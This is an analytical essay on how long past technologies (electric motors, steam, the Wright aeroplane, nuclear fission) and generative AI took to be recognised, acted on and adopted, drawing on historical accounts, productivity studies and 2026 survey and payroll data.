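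The match between 26.2 and 26.4 is weaker evidence than it looks. David extrapolated the 1997 computer figure from data that ended in 1992, and he wrote that such resemblances are more likely than not to be coincidences. His better argument is that firms reorganise slowly even when prices fall fast. The electrical case gave economists in 1990 a reason not to dismiss computers, but David did not offer it as a forecast, and it gave them no way to predict when the gains would come.

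### Was reorganisation really the obstacle?

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) poses a more serious challenge by examining whether factories with cheap electricity also had to wait decades for the gains. Power was hard to send over long distances at first, so cheap electricity was mostly available near hydroelectric plants.

The study covered 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940. Within each area, it compared productivity growth in industries that had used a lot of power in 1890 with growth in industries that had used little. It then tested whether the gap was wider within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant than farther away. This method removes the effects of any advantage a place gave all its industries and any trend an industry followed everywhere.

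By 1900, being near hydropower had raised labour productivity in a power-intensive industry by 4 percent relative to an industry that needed little power. The difference reached about 11 percent by 1920 and then stayed roughly constant. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, power-intensive industries near hydropower also had more capital per worker and a different mix of jobs, so their factories were reorganising quickly. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries across the whole country, regardless of location, they found no clear productivity gain until 1930. They concluded that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable electricity rather than the difficulty of reorganising.

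This supports a long lag for the country as a whole and a shorter one for factories that could get cheap power. Even the shorter lag was about 17 years from the first factory motor. The evidence is also consistent with David's account of the 1920s, because the advantage of being near hydropower stopped growing around 1920, just as national productivity began to rise rapidly. A comparison between places cannot detect a gain that reaches all of them at once, so it would miss much of the benefit if unit drive spread everywhere in that decade.

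Damron followed individual factories, using records of 714 cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent over that period. Mills that electrified raised their labour productivity by 10 percent and their total factor productivity by 9 percent, relative to mills that did not. Additional machines and power explained little of the gain. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also more productive than those that kept some steam or water power. Both results suggest that rearranging the work mattered, as David had argued, although the records do not describe the layouts. In other industries, Damron found that factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, which supports the view of Fiszbein and colleagues that access to power was important.

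A gain of 9 percent per factory is hard to reconcile with the productivity growth credited to electricity in the 1920s. If every factory had switched during that decade and gained 9 percent, the change would have added about 0.9 percentage points a year to manufacturing productivity growth, less than the estimates of 1.3 to 2.7. Only about a quarter of factory power changed over. New factories probably gained more than old mills, and factories that already had motors may have gained again when they moved from group drive to unit drive. Unless these other gains were large, the estimates are too high.

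### Steam power in Britain

Steam took even longer to affect growth. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient one in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam boosted British growth only after 1830, about 60 years after Watt's patent and nearly 120 years after Newcomen's engine.

The need to redesign the factory floor is a less likely explanation for this delay. Devine notes that American factories kept the same methods of carrying power to their machines when they changed from water to steam. Steam still spread slowly in the United States, and Damron cites research that attributes much of this to the money owners had already sunk into water power. A technology can therefore take decades to spread even when its users have little to reorganise.

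## The Wright brothers' aeroplane, 1903 to 1908

For more than four years after the Wright brothers' first flight, most informed people did not believe that anyone had flown an aeroplane. Factory owners around 1900 argued about what an electric motor would cost them, but nobody doubted that it ran.

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made and repaired bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, first flew under power on December 17, 1903, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. American Heritage gives the lengths of that day's four flights as 120, 175, 180 and 852 feet. The longest lasted 59 seconds. The machine could not yet turn, and it tended to dive into the sand.

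The brothers continued flying in a cow pasture eight miles from Dayton, next to an electric railway. They flew their first full circle on September 20, 1904, but spent only 45 minutes in the air that year, according to Dayton History Books' *Experiments of 1904*, a chapter from Fred Kelly's authorised biography. They improved most in the autumn of 1905, flying 11 miles on September 26 and about 24 miles in 38 minutes on October 5, when they landed only because the fuel ran out. They made one more short flight on October 16 and did not fly again until May 1908.

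### Offers and refusals

The brothers first offered their machine to the US government on January 18, 1905. Their letter (Wright and Wright, 1905) reported 105 flights in the previous year, two of them five minutes long, and suggested that the Army could use aeroplanes for scouting and carrying messages. The War Department's Board of Ordnance and Fortification replied that it did not pay for experiments and that the machine was evidently not yet practical. The brothers had not asked it to pay for experiments.

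The Wrights wrote again on October 9, four days after the 24-mile flight, this time proposing that the Army accept a machine only after it had flown at least 25 miles in a trial. The Board sent back the same paragraph about experiments and asked for drawings. When the brothers asked what the machine would have to do, the Board decided on October 24 that it did "not care to formulate any requirements" until someone had shown a machine able "to produce horizontal flight and to carry an operator". Dayton History Books' *U. S. Army Not Interested*, another chapter of Kelly's biography, prints these letters.

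European governments were more interested. The British sent officers to Dayton and asked for terms, but declined in December 1906. A French syndicate signed a contract for $200,000 on December 30, 1905 and deposited $5,000, according to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*. A French commission then questioned witnesses in Dayton and recommended the purchase. By then a crisis with Germany over Morocco had passed, and the French government would pay only on new conditions, which the brothers refused.

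### How people came to believe it

On January 13, 1906, Scientific American published *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*, which doubted the distances that the brothers had reported to a French officer. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had never successfully launched his own man-carrying machine. The magazine also thought it impossible that American reporters could have missed the story, since a reporter "comes down the chimney when the door is locked in his face".

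In March the brothers sent the Aero Club of America a statement naming 17 witnesses, among them a bank president, an assistant city auditor and two nearby farmers. Scientific American then mailed questions to all 17, and 11 answered. On April 7 the magazine accepted that the flights had taken place, in *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906). The Aero Club had already congratulated the brothers, although none of its members had seen them fly.

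Few others believed the reports. The leading German aeronautical journal had called them an American bluff. Henry Weaver, an Ohio businessman who had spent a day in Dayton asking questions, had sent the Aero Club de France a favourable report. Its members argued over it late into the night, and nearly all stayed sceptical. Kelly's *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown* describes how doubt persisted in the American press even in May 1908, when the brothers returned to Kitty Hawk to practise and reporters hid in the woods for four days and watched them fly. A Cleveland editor who received an early report by telegraph told the correspondent to "cut out the wild-cat stuff". A leading magazine rejected one eyewitness's article because it did not "seem to qualify either as fact or fiction".

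Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans, France, that August. Shortly before the first flight, Ernest Archdeacon, a prominent member of the French club, was telling people in the grandstand what was wrong with the machine's design, according to Dayton History Books. French aviators soon conceded, including Léon Delagrange, who said "Nous sommes battus" ("We are beaten"), as Van Hare (2016) recounts in *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*. Delagrange set a French record of just under 30 minutes on September 6, and Wilbur stayed up for an hour and a half on September 21.

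In September Orville flew at Fort Myer, an Army post near Washington. Fewer than a thousand people came to the first flight, and Kelly reports that they gasped when the machine left the ground. A crash later that month killed the officer flying with Orville, but by then people had stopped arguing over whether the brothers could fly.

The recognition lag was therefore about four years and eight months. Scientific American and the Aero Club of America took about two years and four months, still far longer than the seven to nine months specialists took to accept the transistor.

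### What caused the delay

Kelly blamed other people's disbelief and denied that the brothers were secretive. They had invited the press to their pasture in May 1904, and about a dozen reporters came. The engine misfired and the machine never left the ground. The next day it flew about 60 feet, and none of the reporters came back. Later, passengers on the electric railway saw longer flights and asked the Dayton Daily News why it had not covered them. Its city editor, Dan Kumler, told Kelly, "We just didn't believe it."

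Wilbur's letters contradict the claim about secrecy. In October 1904 he wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that the brothers had decided to keep their experiments "strictly secret for the present". A year later he complained to Chanute that friends they had "unwisely permitted" to watch had talked, that a newspaper had printed the story, and that the brothers had stopped flying as a result. The brothers did not want reporters to see them fly, though Kelly was probably right that any determined reporter could have seen a flight in 1905.

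The brothers were secretive partly because they lacked a patent, which they applied for in 1903 and received in 1906. Scientific American gave the lack of protection as the brothers' reason for withholding photographs and data. But they waited another two years before flying in public, so the patent explains only part of the delay.

The Wrights kept their machine out of sight largely because they wanted to sell it first. Wilbur told Chanute in October 1905 that they had never intended to show it before agreeing on its purchase. They thought this was fair because a buyer would owe nothing if the machine failed its trial. But governments would not sign for a machine they had not seen. When the British military attaché in Washington asked to watch a flight, the brothers offered him conversations with witnesses instead.

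About 56 months passed between the brothers' first flight and Wilbur's first public one. During the first 22, they were turning a machine that could barely fly into a practical one, and there was some reason to doubt them. For the other 34, they had a practical aeroplane and kept it out of sight, much as AI companies keep some of their models in-house. By this rough count, the pause in flying accounts for about three fifths of the delay in recognition, though the buyers' disbelief helped to prolong the pause.

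The shortage of independent witnesses was a smaller obstacle than it seems, because anyone could take a train to Dayton and ask for the evidence. Weaver and the French commission both left Dayton convinced, though neither saw a flight. Few people thought the trip worthwhile. Newspaper editors believed nothing had happened and so printed nothing, and many readers took the lack of coverage as proof that there had been no flights.

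A. I. Root, an Ohio dealer in beekeeping supplies, did go. He saw the first circular flight in September 1904 and wrote about the brothers in his own magazine, Gleanings in Bee Culture. Kelly reports that Root also sent Scientific American an eyewitness account, free to print, and that the editor did nothing with it.

The early press reports were badly garbled. *Collecting Wright Brother First Flight Magazines* (2025) quotes Scientific American's issue of December 26, 1903, which reported that the machine started from the top of a 100-foot dune and flew "some three miles", nearly 19 times the true distance over the ground. Chanute told a French enquirer that the newspapers had exaggerated considerably. Such errors probably made people more suspicious at first, but they can't explain the doubts of 1906, because by then Scientific American had accurate distances and still didn't believe them.

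Langley's failure shaped expectations from the start. His machine, built with government money, failed on October 7 and again on December 8, 1903, nine days before the Wrights succeeded. After a famous scientist with public funding had failed, it seemed unlikely that two unknown bicycle makers without such funding had succeeded. The Board's refusal to pay for experiments also looks less foolish so soon after Langley's machine had gone into the Potomac River. The astronomer Simon Newcomb had added to the doubt with an article in October 1903 arguing that human flight was impractical. These doubts help explain why people demanded strong evidence. Public flights supplied that evidence within weeks once they began, so low expectations alone would not have delayed recognition for nearly five years.

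### Wilbur Wright's forecast

The brothers themselves misjudged when flight would come. In a speech in Paris on November 5, 1908, quoted by Great Aviation Quotes, Wilbur recalled telling Orville in 1901, two years before they flew, that "men would not fly for 50 years".

Wilbur had reasons to be pessimistic in 1901. That summer's glider produced only about a third of the lift the brothers had calculated, and it sometimes turned the opposite way from what the pilot intended. The exact number of years he predicted is uncertain, because in another version of the story he said a thousand, and by 1908 he was telling it as a joke against himself. Even so, few people knew more about the problem than he did, and by his own account his prediction was off by 48 years.

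Other builders were too optimistic. Hiram Maxim, Clément Ader and Langley each built full-sized machines, presumably expecting them to fly, and Chanute counted all three as failures. Builders know which problems they have not solved, but that is weak evidence of how long solving them will take.

### From belief to use

The demonstrations also taught other builders how to fly properly. The Wrights' patents had been available for some time, but *The Decade After* argues that other builders did not fully understand the need to control an aeroplane in all three directions of rotation until the brothers flew in public. Progress was then very fast, partly because the European powers were in an arms race.

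| Event | Date | Years since the first flight |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific American accepts the flights | April 1906 | 2 |
| US Army agrees to buy an aeroplane if it passes a trial | early 1908 | 4 |
| Public flights end the dispute | August–September 1908 | 5 |
| Italian pilots use aeroplanes in war, in Libya | 1911 | 8 |
| European armies go to war with several hundred aeroplanes | 1914 | 11 |
| Daily passenger flights begin between London and Paris | 1919 | 16 |
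| More people cross the Atlantic by air than by sea | late 1950s | about 54 |

The Army made its agreement before most of the public believed the Wrights could fly, but the commitment was small. The price was $25,000, and the Army would owe nothing unless the machine could carry two people for an hour and reach 40 miles an hour. If the action lag ends only when governments spend heavily, the lag was closer to eight or ten years.

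The adoption lag depends on who the users are. Armies took up aeroplanes within about a decade, because even a fragile machine that carried one observer was useful for scouting. Airlines needed aeroplanes that could carry paying passengers safely and on schedule, as well as airfields, navigation and weather forecasts. The effect lag is harder to estimate because air transport is a small share of all work. By the rule for productivity gains given earlier, even a large saving in travel time would barely change the national figures.

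### Why a demonstration could settle it

Seeing Wilbur fly settled most of the argument, because people broadly agreed on what counted as flying. The Army had described it in 1905 as horizontal flight with an operator aboard. French enthusiasts had offered prizes for flights of set distances, and in January 1908 Henri Farman won one for a circular flight of at least one kilometre. The Wrights had flown their first circle, of about 1.25 kilometres, more than three years earlier.

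Invention & Technology's *How The Airplane Learned To Fly* disagrees about the early years, arguing that at first "No one knew what flight was." This argument has some merit. One neighbour in Dayton believed the brothers had flown at Kitty Hawk but attributed it to special conditions on the coast, and it is unclear whether a hop of a few seconds into a strong wind counts as flying. People still dispute who flew first, and Brazilian schools credit Alberto Santos-Dumont, who flew 60 and then 220 metres in France in 1906.

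These disputes concern short, borderline flights. A ninety-minute flight with turns met every proposed definition, and spectators needed no expertise to judge it. AGI has no agreed test of that kind, so a demonstration could convince some experts while others still disputed whether it counted.

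## Nuclear fission, 1938 to the 1970s

Physicists accepted nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, within weeks of hearing about it. They discussed bombs and power stations years before anyone could build either. Atomic bombs destroyed two cities less than seven years after the discovery, but nuclear power took about 35 years to supply 3 percent of the world's electricity.

### A result that anyone could check

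In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in their Berlin laboratory. They expected to produce elements about as heavy as uranium, but they found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. Hahn reported this to Lise Meitner, a physicist who had worked with them until she fled Germany that summer. He told her that he and Strassmann could not hush up the results, even if they were "perhaps physically absurd", as Stuewer recounts in *Bringing the news of fission to America* (1985).

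Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch, also a physicist, found the explanation over Christmas in Sweden. An existing theory treated the nucleus as a drop of liquid held together by surface tension. Frisch calculated that uranium's electric charge nearly cancels this tension, so a small disturbance could split the drop, and the two halves would fly apart with about 200 million electron volts of energy. By comparison, burning fuel releases a few electron volts per atom. Meitner separately calculated that the halves would weigh slightly less than the original nucleus. By Einstein's formula E = mc², the missing mass would account for the 200 million electron volts. When Frisch described this to Niels Bohr, the leading authority on the nucleus, on January 3, 1939, Bohr agreed within five minutes.

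Frisch detected the fission fragments in Copenhagen on January 13. Bohr reached New York three days later. He had promised to say nothing until Frisch and Meitner's paper was in press, but his travelling companion did not know this and told a meeting at Princeton about fission that evening. Physicists at Columbia University repeated the experiment on January 25, followed by two more groups on January 28 and one at Berkeley on January 31.

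They could do this because their laboratories already had the equipment. In an interview published by the American Institute of Physics, John Dunning of Columbia recalled that he fetched a standard neutron source from the 13th floor and put it beside a chamber containing uranium. About once a minute, a huge pulse appeared on the screen. His group stopped at about 11 that night, convinced that they had seen something new.

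The recognition lag for fission itself was therefore about six weeks. Physicists who doubted Hahn's result could check it in an afternoon, while checking the Wrights' claims from France meant crossing the Atlantic to question witnesses. The theory also explained the result and gave the energy released per atom, so people could see why fission mattered before anyone built a useful device.

Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, a history for the US Department of Energy, notes that Enrico Fermi had already split uranium in Rome in 1934 without realising it. Many physicists thought he had made new elements heavier than uranium. If the count starts then, recognition took more than four years, about as long as for the aeroplane. It was fast only after Hahn and Strassmann had identified the barium, and some people argue that AGI will arrive without such a clear signal.

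### Szilard and Fermi

Splitting a few atoms at a time releases too little energy to be useful, so practical use required a chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one fission cause others. If each fission causes k more on average, one fission becomes kⁿ after n rounds. The reaction dies out if k is below 1. If k is 2, about 80 rounds are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

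The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of this in 1933 and patented it, but he could not find an element that would work. On December 21, 1938, two days after Hahn first wrote to Meitner, he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He cancelled the request in January, after the news reached him.

Szilard wanted physicists to keep any further results from Germany. Fermi, by then at Columbia, responded "Nuts!" According to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), which he recorded about twenty years later, Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 percent is not remote if people may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi were both trying to be conservative, Fermi by playing the possibility down and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

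Fermi's estimate was reasonable, because nobody had yet shown that fission released any neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and in March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi's group found them too. Fermi thought scientists had a duty to publish, but he agreed to delay publication if the majority wished it.

The attempt at secrecy failed because of a third group, led by Frédéric Joliot in Paris. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists and several American laboratories were ready to cooperate. The French doubted that everyone would keep such an agreement, and feared losing credit and funding to someone who broke it. They had already published the discovery that fission releases neutrons, and in April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the actual number is about 2.5).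 This second paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Open publication therefore shortened the recognition lag for everyone, including the German government, which Szilard feared most.

Secrecy came a year later and probably did matter. In the spring of 1940 Fermi found that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but the head of his department persuaded him to withhold it. German scientists then measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a much scarcer material, which they never got enough of. By that summer American physicists were withholding nearly all sensitive work on fission.

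### Why governments waited

Fermi briefed the US Navy in March 1939, and it asked to be kept informed. On August 2, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted. Roosevelt did not hear about it until October 11, but he then quickly appointed a committee on uranium. According to Szilard, the Army's representative said at the first meeting that it usually took two wars to learn whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. The physicist Eugene Wigner replied that in that case the Army's budget could perhaps be cut, and the representative let the physicists have the money for graphite.

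The first $6,000 for uranium research arrived in February 1940. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account published in 1945, reports that by November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000 in all. A single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars by then, so the government was willing to pay for military research but gave uranium a low priority.

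Officials had some technical grounds for this. A chain reaction in ordinary uranium depends on slow neutrons, and a bomb that relied on them would burst within about a ten-thousandth of a second, before it had released much more energy than an ordinary explosive. Uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, makes up only about one atom in 140 and is very hard to separate because it is chemically identical to the rest. Gosling reports that one of the instruments available in 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to collect a gram of uranium-235.

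The outlook changed in early 1940, when Frisch, who had moved to Birmingham in England, and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee, estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Fast neutrons would be enough to sustain a chain reaction in pure uranium-235, and each round of fission would take a few billionths of a second, so most of the 80 rounds could happen before the metal flew apart. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) put the smallest explosive mass at 600 grams. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern figure as about 46 kilograms. The 1940 estimate was too low by a factor of more than 70 because Frisch and Peierls overestimated how readily uranium-235 splits. But an aircraft can carry even 46 kilograms, while the bombs that physicists had imagined until then needed tons of natural uranium.

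The British government set up a group of physicists, codenamed the MAUD Committee, to investigate. They began "with more skepticism than belief" (MAUD Committee, 1941). By July 1941 they had concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant to produce enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and they expected it to yield enough uranium-235 for one bomb by late 1943.

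In May 1941 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's military research, that a bomb was impossible before 1945. This forecast was more accurate than the British one, which was about a year and a half too early. But the British had given Bush estimates of the material needed and its cost, a way to produce it, and a date that might fall within the war. Even so, the chairman of the American uranium committee put the British reports in his safe without showing them to his members, according to the Nuclear Museum, and an Australian physicist had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied.

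On October 9, 1941, 31 months after Fermi's visit to the Navy, Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt, who approved a larger research programme. A new Academy review in November put the cost of separating enough uranium-235 at $50–100 million. Bush had decided to expand the work before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, although the war then removed most limits on spending. In December 1942 Bush's *Present Status and Future Program* requested at least $315 million, about a thousand times the total approved up to November 1941.

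Fear of a German bomb influenced all of these decisions. Gosling writes that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, so the fear was mistaken. Without that fear, governments would probably have waited much longer, because they had to pay before anyone could prove that a bomb would work. The MAUD Committee admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale. The US government had turned down a working aeroplane in 1905, but Roosevelt approved the larger bomb programme more than a year before Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on December 2, 1942.

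### Power stations

Many physicists had expected civilian uses to come first. Weart reports that in 1939 Joliot's group thought industrial power was much closer than weapons. Fermi was confident about a reactor that year but saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". They were right to doubt that a bomb could be made of natural uranium, but they had not considered separating out enough of the rare isotope to make one.

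The Chicago reactor produced about half a watt on its first run. The first nuclear station to feed a public grid, at Obninsk in the Soviet Union, opened in June 1954 with an output of about five megawatts. Britain's Calder Hall followed in 1956 and also made plutonium for weapons. Nuclear power supplied about 3 percent of the world's electricity in 1973. Its share peaked at about 17 percent in the mid-1990s and has since fallen to around 9 percent.

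| Event | Date | Years from the discovery (December 1938) | Years from the first reactor (December 1942) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several laboratories confirm fission | January 1939 | 0.1 | 3.9 before |
| First US government money | February 1940 | 1.2 | 2.8 before |
| Roosevelt approves a larger programme | October 1941 | 2.8 | 1.2 before |
| Bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki | August 1945 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
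| First nuclear power on a public grid | June 1954 | 15.5 | 11.6 |
| About 3 percent of world electricity | 1973 | about 35 | about 31 |
| Peak share, about 17 percent | mid-1990s | about 57 | about 53 |

The first reactor fits the definition of a first working system better than the 1938 experiment, which released no useful energy. The action lag, counted from the reactor's first run, is negative because the government had already committed itself. Experts had also already recognized fission, though they still disagreed about whether a chain reaction would work. Because the project was secret, the public learned of the reactor only after the bombs fell, 32 months after it first ran.

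The military delay is 6.6 years from the discovery of fission and 2.7 years from the first reactor. The choice between these starting dates hardly changes the civilian delay. The military delay is only three weeks from the first American bomb test, on July 16, 1945, because the government had already built the factories, trained the crews and chosen the targets.

A bomb also had a single customer, a government at war that needed only a few and cared little about the price. The MAUD Committee calculated that uranium would be considerably cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same damage. A power station had to sell the same electricity as a coal plant for decades, at a price customers would pay. Electricity companies already owned plants that worked, like the factory owners with sound steam engines. It took more than 400 reactors for nuclear power to reach its peak share of electricity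 generation.

Even that share was too small to show in productivity figures. Suppose electricity accounts for 3 percent of the economy's costs and nuclear stations produced 17 percent of that electricity at a saving of 20 percent. By the rule given earlier, productivity would have risen by about 0.1 percent (0.03 × 0.17 × 0.20) over forty years. The effect lag for nuclear power therefore has no end date, although fission had changed military planning by 1945.

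## Generative AI in the economy, 2022 to 2026

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. It became famous in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. People dispute whether any such system is AGI yet, but generative AI is the closest precedent for how an economy adopts a machine that does mental work. It is also much better documented than the older cases, because economists have tracked it through regular surveys and monthly payroll records almost from the start.

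### How many people use it

Published figures for AI use at work in the United States range from 16 to 78 percent, mostly because the surveys cover different people and use different questions. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) ask workers a yes-or-no question every quarter. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how often employees use AI, on a scale from daily to never. The Census Bureau surveys firms, and Esposito and Zhang give its result for October 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys senior executives, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares their answers with the other surveys' results.

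| Who answered | What they were asked | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed adults aged 18–64 | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | second quarter of 2026 | 45% yes |
| Employees aged 18 and over | How often they use AI in their role | August 2026 | 16% daily, 32% at least a few times a week, 53% at least a few times a year |
| Firms with employees | Whether they used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks | October 2026 | 24% yes |
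| Senior executives | Whether their firm uses AI | November 2025 | 78% of workers are at firms that do |

Firm size explains part of the gap between the last two rows. According to Allen, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers. If all of these firms and no others used AI, fewer than 1 percent of firms would be users, but most people would work for one. But when the Census Bureau's *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weighted the bureau's survey answers by employment, the share rose only from 18 to 32 percent, still far below 78. Allen suggests that firms answering the Census survey may count only substantial uses, and that executives may feel pressure to say they use AI.

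The survey's wording also affects the measured adoption rate. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI only "in producing goods or services". When it changed this to any business function, the share of firms saying yes rose almost at once from about 10 to 17 percent, because firms could now count uses such as marketing and accounting, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). That increase was as large as the growth over the next eleven months. Another break in the data may follow, because since October 19, 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", as an executive order requires, with a reminder that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The 24 percent figure comes from the wording used before this latest change.

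Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey series is the best guide to the trend because they have kept the same question. In August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT came out, a third of workers said they used generative AI. The share rose by only 12 percentage points over the next 21 months. If use followed the S-shaped curve described earlier at its recent pace, it would take another six to eight years to reach 90 percent of workers. This estimate assumes that nearly every worker is a possible user, which was not true of computers.

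### Four technologies on one clock

Esposito and Zhang compare this with earlier technologies by counting years from what they call the first usable product. For electricity they choose the power line from Niagara Falls to Buffalo in 1896, for computers the first mass-market personal computers in 1977, and for the internet its commercial opening in 1995. For AI they choose GPT-2, a text-generating program that OpenAI announced in February 2019.

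| Share of workers using it at work | After about 5 years | After about 7 years | After 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer (from 1977) | no survey | 25% | 46% |
| Internet (from 1995) | 26% | 42% | not given |
| Generative AI (from 2019) | 33% | 45% | still to come |

By this measure, generative AI has spread at work about as fast as the internet and much faster than the personal computer. Electric motors spread even more slowly, supplying about a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara power line opened.

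The comparison depends on the starting points, and some of them are debatable. Factories had been using electric motors for 13 years by 1896, so counting from the Niagara date makes electricity's spread look faster than it was. GPT-2 mainly interested researchers, and few people could have used it for their jobs. If AI is dated from ChatGPT instead, workers adopted it considerably faster than they did the internet, and 45 percent were using it after three and a half years.

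Generative AI's lead over computers is better supported, because it also holds when adoption is measured from each technology's original breakthrough. Esposito and Zhang date these breakthroughs to the microprocessor in 1971 and AlexNet, an image-recognition program, in 2012. Thirteen years after the microprocessor, 25 percent of workers used a computer, while 45 percent used generative AI less than fourteen years after AlexNet.

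A fast start is less surprising for generative AI than it would have been for the older technologies, because firms had spent the previous forty years installing the computers and internet connections it runs on. An office that wanted computers in 1980 had to buy them, but a worker who wanted to try ChatGPT in 2022 already had a computer and an internet connection. An AGI would have the same advantage, at least for desk work. But we can infer little from this about how soon firms will reorganise, which was the slow part for both computers and motors.

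### Wide use, few changes

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, examined which tasks workers use generative AI for. Their survey identified each worker's occupation and listed its ten most important tasks, according to a government database. Workers ticked the tasks they performed, then those they regularly used generative AI for. The results come from four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 people, not all of them employed.

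One paper describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". More than 20 percent of workers used generative AI in four out of five occupations, but the share passed 70 percent in only one occupation in six and in no single task. In most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used it, so two people with the same job often differed in whether they used it.

There are signs that workers will use AI for more tasks over time. Experienced users applied it to more tasks, and people whose work included a task that suits AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks. Bick and colleagues think workers may have to put some effort into learning to use AI for one clear purpose, after which further uses take little effort. But the pattern could also arise because enthusiasts start earlier and do more with AI.

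Other surveys suggest that users spend little time with AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than two thirds of them used AI regularly, but their use averaged only an hour and a half a week.

Few firms have changed how they work. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 64 percent of the firms using generative AI said they had changed nothing about the business to use it. About 15 percent had trained staff, another 15 percent had built new ways of working, and just over 1 percent had hired anyone with AI skills. Gallup found in May 2026 that 65 percent of employees at organisations with AI thought it had helped their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done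 there.

These answers fit David's account of electricity, in which the first factories replaced the steam engine with a motor and changed nothing else. They fit less well with the J-curve, the idea that reorganising lowers measured productivity before raising it. If most firms have reorganised nothing, they can't have made much unmeasured investment in reorganisation, so the J-curve is a poor explanation for any missing productivity gains so far. A few large firms that have spent heavily might be an exception, since they would barely affect the results of a survey that counts firms.

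### Pay, hours and young workers

The most detailed evidence on individual workers comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of pay and hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and in 2024, covering 11 occupations in which chatbots seemed especially useful. They then compared changes in pay and hours between workers who adopted chatbots and workers who did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any steady difference between the two groups, such as adopters having been better paid all along.

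Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no effect on pay or hours, and their estimates ruled out effects larger than 2 percent two years after adoption. The result held for heavy users, early-career jobs and workplaces that had invested heavily. Chatbots were nonetheless in use. In the 2026 version of the paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they reported that most employers in the occupations they studied had chatbot initiatives and that many workers had new tasks connected with AI.

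The study has two main limitations. Its records end in December 2024, according to a summary of the research, so they miss the more capable systems of 2025 and 2026. Pay and hours are also indirect measures of a technology's usefulness. A worker who becomes 3 percent more productive may still earn the same salary for the same hours, while the gain goes to the employer or the customer, or makes the worker's day easier.

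American payroll data gave a more worrying result. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of workers, and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to other jobs. This estimate allowed for shocks that hit whole firms, such as a bad year at one employer. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

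The gap has since grown to 19 percent, according to the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses data through June. The paper found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

A relative gap of 19 percent can arise without 19 percent of the jobs disappearing. The gap would be the same if young people's employment fell from 100 to 81 in the exposed occupations and stayed at 100 in the less exposed ones, or if it stayed at 100 in the exposed occupations and grew to about 123 in the others. A graduate who gives up programming to become a nurse also widens the gap twice, by leaving one group and joining the other, without being out of work.

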